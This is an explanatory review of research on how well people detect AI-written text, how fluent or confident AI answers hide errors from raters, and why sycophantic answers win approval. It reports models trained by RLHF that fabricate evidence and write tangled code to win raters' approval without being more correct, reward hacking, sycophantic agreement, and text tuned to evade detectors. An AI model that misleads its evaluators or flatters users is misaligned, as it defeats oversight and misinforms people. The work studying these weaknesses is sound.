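Even before ChatGPT, most people could only guess whether a person or an AI had written a text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real profiles and the rest from language models of the time. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50–52% of the time. Participants who earned a bonus for right answers scored 51.6%, and those told after each guess whether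 they were right scored 51.2%.

But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than coin-flippers would. They shared some ideas about how AI writes, and most of these ideas were wrong:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It actually pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | A person |
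| "I" and "my", or talk of family | A person | Neither |

Another 1,300 crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. Guessing "AI" whenever at least a third of a profile's raters called it nonsensical or repetitive gives the right answer 58.8% of the time. That is still poor, but the participants' mistaken ideas kept them from doing even that well.

Readers' predictable mistakes are easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used them to create AI profiles meant to seem as human as possible. New participants judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. Mentioning your family fits what readers expect of a person, but it doesn't make a profile better written or more truthful.

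### Readers who write with language models

Some readers do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic. For each article they had a model write a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Nine freelancers labelled 60 of these articles as human-written or AI-generated and explained each decision.

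Four of the nine readers never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models for work such as editing and copywriting. They flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, with no training or feedback.

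The researchers found the first of these five in a trial with readers of varied backgrounds. They then recruited four more people like that reader, and all four did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But people who edit text may already be closer readers, and nine people are too few to separate that from the effect of using language models.

The five then read 240 more articles, in which the AI texts became harder to spot. In the last batch, OpenAI's o1-pro was told to avoid the giveaways the readers had listed. Across all 300 articles, the readers' majority vote was wrong once, when it labeled an o1-pro article as human. It flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. The best detectors' false-alarm rates are much better supported, because they were measured on thousands of human texts.

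The vote also hid some large individual failures. One reader caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, then 17% of the o1-pro articles and none in the last batch. This reader had begun to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often. Another reader flagged 30% of the human articles as AI in the batch where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI texts. The vote stayed accurate despite these failures because the readers looked for different things, such as the flow of an article or whether its quotations sounded like real speech.

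The clues that worked were quite specific. Readers without experience of AI writing suspected any fancy word, much as Jakesch and colleagues' participants did, while experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. One of them noticed that the same names kept appearing, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah. Knowledge like this goes out of date. The models were all from 2024, and even among these, one reader who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude caught fewer of Claude's articles than of GPT-4o's.

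### How much the task and the reader matter

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI text, images or voices. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. The individual results vary a lot more than that suggests:

| Readers | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 trainee teachers | School essays | 49.9% |
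| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Research manuscripts in their field | 54% |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% |
| 576 Hungarian-speaking adults | Stories in Hungarian | 66% |
| 2 raters of physical therapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |
| 2 expert poets | Poetry | 100% |

Surgeons did little better than chance at telling AI-written from human-written papers about surgery, so knowing the subject is evidently not enough. The type of text doesn't determine accuracy either, since accuracy on personal statements ranges from 56% to 99%.

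Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable detectors. This is fair for the average reader, but the review's method understates the evidence that small groups of skilled readers can do better. It bases each result's uncertainty on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts they read. By that calculation, two people who are always right have a confidence interval that extends down to 34%, so they count as no better than chance. The review also covers only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results from one database, and its 30 studies do not include Russell and colleagues' experiment.

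In some of these studies, people evaluating application statements and manuscripts often mistook the AI documents for human work and also thought they were better than the human-written ones. But failing to recognise AI writing and preferring it are separate results, and poetry shows why it matters who is judging.

In 2024, Porter and Machery published a study in which ChatGPT imitated famous poets. Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) reports that readers who were not literary experts could not tell the imitations from the poets' own work. Readers who did not know the poems' origins rated the chatbot's poems higher on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The researchers' best guess was that readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to understand.

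The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagrees about the poems' merit in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). But a poem can please someone who reads it once and still strike a critic as banal. To find out whether the disagreement comes from differences between readers, you need trained and untrained people to judge the same texts.

### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, studied literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author. They received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of what the new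 passage should contain, and they had no time limit.

The researchers produced AI passages in two ways:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers.
- **Fine-tuning.** For each of 30 living authors, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passages that the experiment would use.

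Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose which was better written. In separate comparisons, they saw the author's original and chose which imitation was closer to it in style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 comparisons.

| Readers | AI passages | Better written: odds ratio | AI chosen | Closer in style: odds ratio | AI chosen |
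|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passage, and one below 1 favours the human passage. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the AI passage 70% of the time, its odds are 70/30, or about 2.3, and the human passage's odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is the AI passage's odds divided by the human passage's odds, or about 5.4. An odds ratio of 5.42 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage 70% of the time, which is a little more than twice as often as the human passage, not five times as often.

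When the AI was only prompted, trained readers strongly preferred the human prose, while general readers preferred the AI prose and saw no difference in how well it matched the author. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose on both quality and match to the author. The least certain of these results is the trained readers' preference on quality, where 58% favored the AI prose, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. Counting both groups together, the fine-tuned AI passages won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. The general readers' preference has some outside support from a blind New York Times quiz, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

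By contrast, detection rates fell after fine-tuning. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% (one of 30) of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage.

### Are detectable traits also flaws?

Fine-tuning made the prose harder to detect as AI-written and more popular with trained readers. Perhaps those readers dislike the same traits that make AI writing detectable. In the comparisons with prompted AI, the odds that trained readers preferred a passage on quality were about 7.5 times lower if it had the highest possible Pangram score than if it had the lowest.

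The 7.5 is roughly the same result as the trained readers' preference for human prose, since 1 divided by their odds ratio of 0.13 is 7.7. The two are close because Pangram scored nearly every human passage close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage close to 1, which made its score practically a label of whether a human or an AI wrote the passage.

The more informative test was about clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and the researchers counted only those that two of them had independently judged to be clichés. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables operates through a third. If passages with high Pangram scores win less often partly because they contain more clichés, the score should predict wins less strongly among passages with the same number of clichés.

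Among trained readers, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the detection penalty before fine-tuning. Adding two other measures of style raised the share to 25.4%. So clichés help give AI away and put trained readers off, but about three quarters of the penalty is unexplained by these measures. The analysis is only correlational, because nobody removed the clichés from a passage and showed it to readers again.

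After fine-tuning, the share of the penalty due to clichés fell to 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning reduces the telltale traits rather than just masking them. But Pangram flags only one fine-tuned passage in 30, so hardly any penalty is left and its breakdown is not very meaningful. The readers' choices are better evidence. Trained readers rejected the prompted prose and mildly preferred the fine-tuned prose, as you would expect if fine-tuning had removed things they disliked.

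General readers did not penalise detectable text. They preferred the prompted passages to the human versions, and may have liked some of the features that made those passages detectable. A detector used as a quality filter would have rejected nearly all the prompted prose and accepted nearly all the fine-tuned prose, without showing whether the fine-tuned prose was any good.

### How far the preference for AI prose extends

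The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The human passages were imitations by early-career writers, so the result doesn't show that anyone prefers AI writing to Han Kang's own. The researchers left the originals out of the quality comparisons because readers might recognise them or find them online. Readers also can't judge much about plot or structure from a 450-word passage. And the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them.

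The models date from 2024, so the figures for prompting are the most likely to be out of date. Newer models may write better from a prompt alone, or they may have different habits that trained readers dislike just as much. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also imperfect, because three models wrote the prompted passages, which covered 50 authors, while GPT-4o alone wrote the fine-tuned ones, which covered 30.

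General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For the prompted passages, it was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among trained ones. After fine-tuning, it was 0.12 among general readers and 0.67 among trained ones. Although 57% of general readers' choices favoured AI, agreement this low means the public didn't share a taste for AI prose. Readers were split on a typical pair, and their slight lean towards AI only shows up over thousands of choices.

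### What each group rewards

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up that looked at the reasons readers gave, used the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges and counted each pair by majority vote. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI passage in 62% of the fine-tuned pairs. These figures are higher than the 73% and 58% for individual choices because majority voting amplifies a preference. If three judges each independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, their majority chooses it about 82% of the time. The number of pairs and the writers' agreement scores also match those in the earlier paper, so this looks like a second count of the same judgements and shouldn't be taken as independent confirmation.

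Lay judges clearly preferred AI writing after the AI was fine-tuned, choosing it in 69% of pairs. In the 150 prompted pairs they chose it 56% of the time, which could easily happen by chance if they had no preference. The paper's abstract is therefore too strong in claiming that they consistently preferred AI writing.

Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The writers gave longer explanations, quoted lines more often, and paid attention to the narrator's point of view and to whether an image served the passage. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. In another pair, a writer praised a passage for its idiosyncratic voice, while a lay judge disliked it because they had to read it twice to understand it.

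The writers' judgement is better informed about literature, but it isn't the right standard for every kind of text. Someone checking a leaflet on drug doses, for example, should want it to be easy to follow. An overseer makes a mistake by treating ratings from people who reward readability as a measure of something else, such as originality or depth.

Being good at judging prose also doesn't seem to make people much better at recognising AI writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred passages were AI-written. One writer was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at telling the difference. Nobody had asked the writers to look for AI while they were judging, though.

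### A difference that measurements missed

In the GPT-2 experiments, word counts identified machine text that readers took for human. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) reports the reverse. In that study, 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and 12 of them saw a notice that an AI detector would analyse their submission. Then 251 judges compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers and picked the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

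Tabach could not find the difference in the texts. Both groups' pieces looked alike in vocabulary, sentence length, pronouns and contractions. They also contained about the same amount of the chatbot's wording. On a scale where 1 is a straight copy, the median was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others.

The effect is small and may not be real. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges correctly picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the overall figure falls to 52.1%. Random guessing would produce a result at least that far from chance, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the judgments reused the same 41 pieces.

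The measurements were also simple. Comparing medians can easily miss a few unusual writers, and a trained classifier might have found differences even where word counts were similar. The experiment suggests that readers may notice more than simple text measurements capture, but it doesn't show that they can outperform a good detector.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

Anyone who claims that AI text is indistinguishable from human text should specify who tried to tell them apart and whether those people knew that some of it might be AI-generated. In one study in Ramos's review, 21 women held conversations with a person and with an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI told the two apart 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not.

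Desai and colleagues found that frontier models recognise AI prose about as well as Pangram does. Given a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates, the models could often name the company whose model had written it, and sometimes the person who wrote a human text. They had more trouble with open-weight models and less-known authors. So even when a developer reports that crowdworkers could not tell its model's writing from a person's, anyone who pastes the same text into a chatbot may get the right answer in seconds.

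## Does fluent writing hide errors from the people checking it?

When raters judge matters of fact, such as a drug dose, rather than matters of taste, such as the quality of a short story, an overseer needs to know the wrong-approval rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that raters accept as correct. Confident and detailed writing can raise this rate, because raters notice in seconds that a claim is well put, but checking it may take an hour. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies, and the best-known measurement is disputed.

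### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first examined what contributes to an overall quality score. One group of crowdworkers scored outputs from several models from 1 to 5, and another group marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in score, and factual errors were associated with a much smaller one.

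The researchers also mixed in some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. Answering the wrong question doesn't make a text less factual, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these outputs. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each detail.

In a second experiment, the models received hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers again marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The table excludes refusals.

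| Hidden instruction | Outputs where crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs where researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Even if everything the crowdworkers marked was a real error, they found only about one in eleven of the errors in authoritative text. Their instructions had told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

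The figures in the right-hand column are less certain than they look, because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 outputs for each instruction. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes. Difficult vocabulary didn't have the same effect as an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex text as in simple text, and the researchers found fewer in the complex text.

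### Style without the knowledge

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained such imitation models and had about 70 crowdworkers compare their answers with ChatGPT's in a blind test on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

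On a test of factual questions, though, imitation training made the models worse. The largest model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81% of the time, up from 13%. When asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

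The crowdworkers rated responses to other prompts, not the factual questions, so the study doesn't show how many errors they missed. The researchers attribute the mismatch to crowdworkers missing many errors. This is plausible, since the crowdworkers were not experts and had little time.

### Longer explanations

A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions and then explain each answer at different lengths and with different degrees of confidence. Across the experiments, 301 participants read the explanations and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

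When people read the models' default explanations, they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little else to go on. The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues also tried matching the wording to the probability that the model assigned to its answer, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Relying on tone therefore works when a confident tone goes with a better chance of being right, but not when the model sounds equally sure of everything.

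Material other than AI prose also makes people overconfident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) measured the confidence of people checking factual claims. When they had supporting material, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgement was wrong. Retrieved passages made them more confident than AI explanations did.

### Medical answers

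More recent evidence from medicine is milder. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people ten accurate and five inaccurate pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's high fever. Depending on the scenario, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate, compared with 62% to 87% for the accurate advice.

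Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had little influence on whether people trusted a chatbot's advice, which seems to contradict the earlier findings. But participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was meant to be tentative, so the study may not have tested a chatbot that sounded hesitant. Denecke and Gabarron also varied accuracy, tone and disclaimers together, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate. They describe the results as exploratory.

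People don't always prefer longer answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to real questions about medication. ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77, but the physicians did better. However, the evaluators recognised nearly every AI answer and may have marked those answers down for that reason.

Longer answers can also be better. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians'. The studies it covers generally found occasional inaccuracies in the AI answers but no major harmful errors. Preferring the longer answer is a mistake only when the extra words are wrong or empty, and a rating alone doesn't show whether they are.

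### Training a model to win approval

None of these researchers trained a model to win over the people checking it. RLHF comes close to doing that, because it rewards approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch. They distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is correctness itself.
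- The human reward is the approval of an individual rater with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, cheap enough to compute for thousands of outputs.

RLHF directly raises only the training reward. If that reward has the same weaknesses as human raters, a model that learns to exploit it may also win more approval from people without being right more often.

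In the reading task, a small model (Llama-2-7B) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had settled which answer was right, and the wrong option was the one that had fooled the most of them. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

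In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program was correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average. Raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

Raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions for each comparison. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

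| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong approvals, before → after | All misjudgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The wrong-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

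Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But a passage of about 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The readers only had time to search it for evidence, so these error rates are for hurried checking.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsense, or the argument drifted into supporting the other answer. After training, the arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had fabricated the statistics.

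Unlike fluent writing, the programs hid errors by being harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on a few tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to spot.

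### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found two serious problems with the reading experiment:

1. The reward model never saw the story. It received the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible.
2. During training, the language model saw only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for 86–88% of them it judged that they did not.

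A model in this position can still learn to sound correct even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the setup with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) Reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while correctness falls, disappeared.

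In a further run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but took the story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking did not come back, so the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop accuracy from falling. Their definition of reward hacking also excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, though such a model may well be getting more persuasive.

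Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the model for the other two setups. The repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured how often raters would approve those answers. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in that task.

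### The reply, and what survives

Wen's team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They wanted to study weak supervision, and a reward model without the story represented a person with no time to check a long article. They said they had never prompted, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that companies without a leading lab's computing budget may have the same problem.

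That is a fair defence of an experiment on weak supervision, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper, which calls its method "a standard RLHF pipeline" and doesn't discuss withholding the story. The reward model was also weaker than the human raters it stood in for, because they had at least three minutes with the passage. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier research that inspired this choice had other help in judging whether an argument was true, such as a tool that verified quotations.

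The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often, or how much, ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But whatever led the models to write as they did, experienced readers with the passage in front of them approved 47% of one model's wrong answers and 70% of another's on the same questions. The programming result is stronger evidence because its reward realistically imitated a hurried check. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63).

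The two teams' experiments also agree that optimising for approval is most dangerous when whoever or whatever gives the approval cannot check whether the answer is right. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the oracle reward. Correctness improved, and wrong approvals rose much less than under the flawed rewards. In the repaired experiment, a reward model that was given the story also improved accuracy, although it had been trained on ordinary human preferences.

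### How much an approval is worth

A rater's approval is evidence that an answer is correct only if raters approve correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})} \times \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

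The last fraction is the evidential weight of an approval. At a weight of 1, an approval tells the overseer nothing.

If raters approve 90% of correct answers, and approve wrong answers at the rates from the reading task with the general reward model, the weight falls from 0.9/0.467, or 1.93, before training to 0.9/0.702, or 1.28, after it. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers when 70% are correct.

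| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Incorrect answers approved, out of 300 | 140 | 211 |
| All approvals | 770 | 841 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 82% | 75% |

The 90% is an assumption, and it overstates the accuracy of the raters in this experiment. After training, about half of the model's answers were correct and the raters misjudged 48.2% of them, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's medical study did much better. Across all scenarios, they agreed that advice was accurate 75% of the time when it was and 23% of the time when it wasn't. That gives an approval a weight of about 3.3, enough to raise a 70% chance that the advice is accurate to 89%.

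Adding raters helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three people believe the same invented statistic, their agreement may add almost nothing to a single approval. If they erred independently, three approvals with a weight of 1.28 each would have a combined weight of 2.1, slightly more than a single approval had before training.

### What a rising approval rate hides

In the table, the overall approval rate rises from 77% to 84% although the model is right exactly as often as before. Approval would also have reached 84% if correctness had risen from 70% to 86% and wrong answers had become no more convincing. A developer who tracked only approval would see the same improvement in both cases, and training that rewards approval alone will favour whichever change is easier for the model to learn.

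Correcting for one known bias may not solve this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that preference data contain a slight bias towards longer answers, which RLHF greatly amplifies. A uniform length penalty can remove useful information, and it leaves the pressure to please raters in place. The paper argues that this pressure may shift to other features that raters reward, most likely expressed confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts justify).

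## Why are flattering answers rated as better?

Fluent writing can win approval by making errors hard to notice. Sycophancy, or undue agreement and flattery, can win it because the reader likes what the answer says. It takes several forms:

- **Factual agreement.** A user suggests a wrong answer, or objects to a right one, and the model goes along with it.
- **Praise.** A user shares a poem, and the model compliments it more than it deserves.
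- **Validation of conduct.** A user describes treating someone badly, and the model approves.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, which includes validating users' conduct. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the user's claim but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

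### How ratings reward agreement

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. When the researchers replied to Claude 1.3's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

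Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human ratings, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in those ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of rated answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

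They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer, which agreed with the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else's mistake, so their errors look more like the failures to spot false claims described in the previous section than a preference for being agreed with.

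Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 but not others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so ratings can't be the only cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the ratings, separating deserved agreement from undeserved. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a newer collection from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

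There were exceptions. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. For such claims in Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's voters may have rewarded agreement more because they judge answers to their own questions, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

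These findings weaken the simple explanation that raters want flattery. But RLHF can turn a small preference into a strong tendency, as in the ten-sentence example, and a reward model trained on many examples of deserved agreement may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a cause outside the ratings. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

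### Eleven models and a human baseline

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They measured how often a model approved of what the user had done or planned to do:

$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit approvals}}{\text{explicit approvals} + \text{explicit disapprovals}}$$

They report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the average includes a set of Reddit posts for which the human rate was zero, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. On that reading, the results are:

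| Prompts | People approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | no baseline | 47% |

The Reddit result is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked only posts that the community had condemned. This set the human approval rate at zero, while a model answering at random would have approved of about half the posts. The advice questions are better evidence that models favour the user, because nobody selected them by verdict. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers took an explicit position and counted towards the rate, but other ways of counting the remaining answers gave the same overall pattern.

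Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University commented on the paper in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the human baseline, because highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk to each other. Meng adds that "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

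In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their baseline was people with no stake in the conflict, since users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results when they used crowdworkers instead. We still don't know whether models are more approving than a user's friends would be. The 49% measures how far models depart from outsiders' judgement, which is the relevant comparison for someone who wants an outside opinion.

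### What approval does to the person who receives it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined they had written a Reddit post that the community had condemned, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

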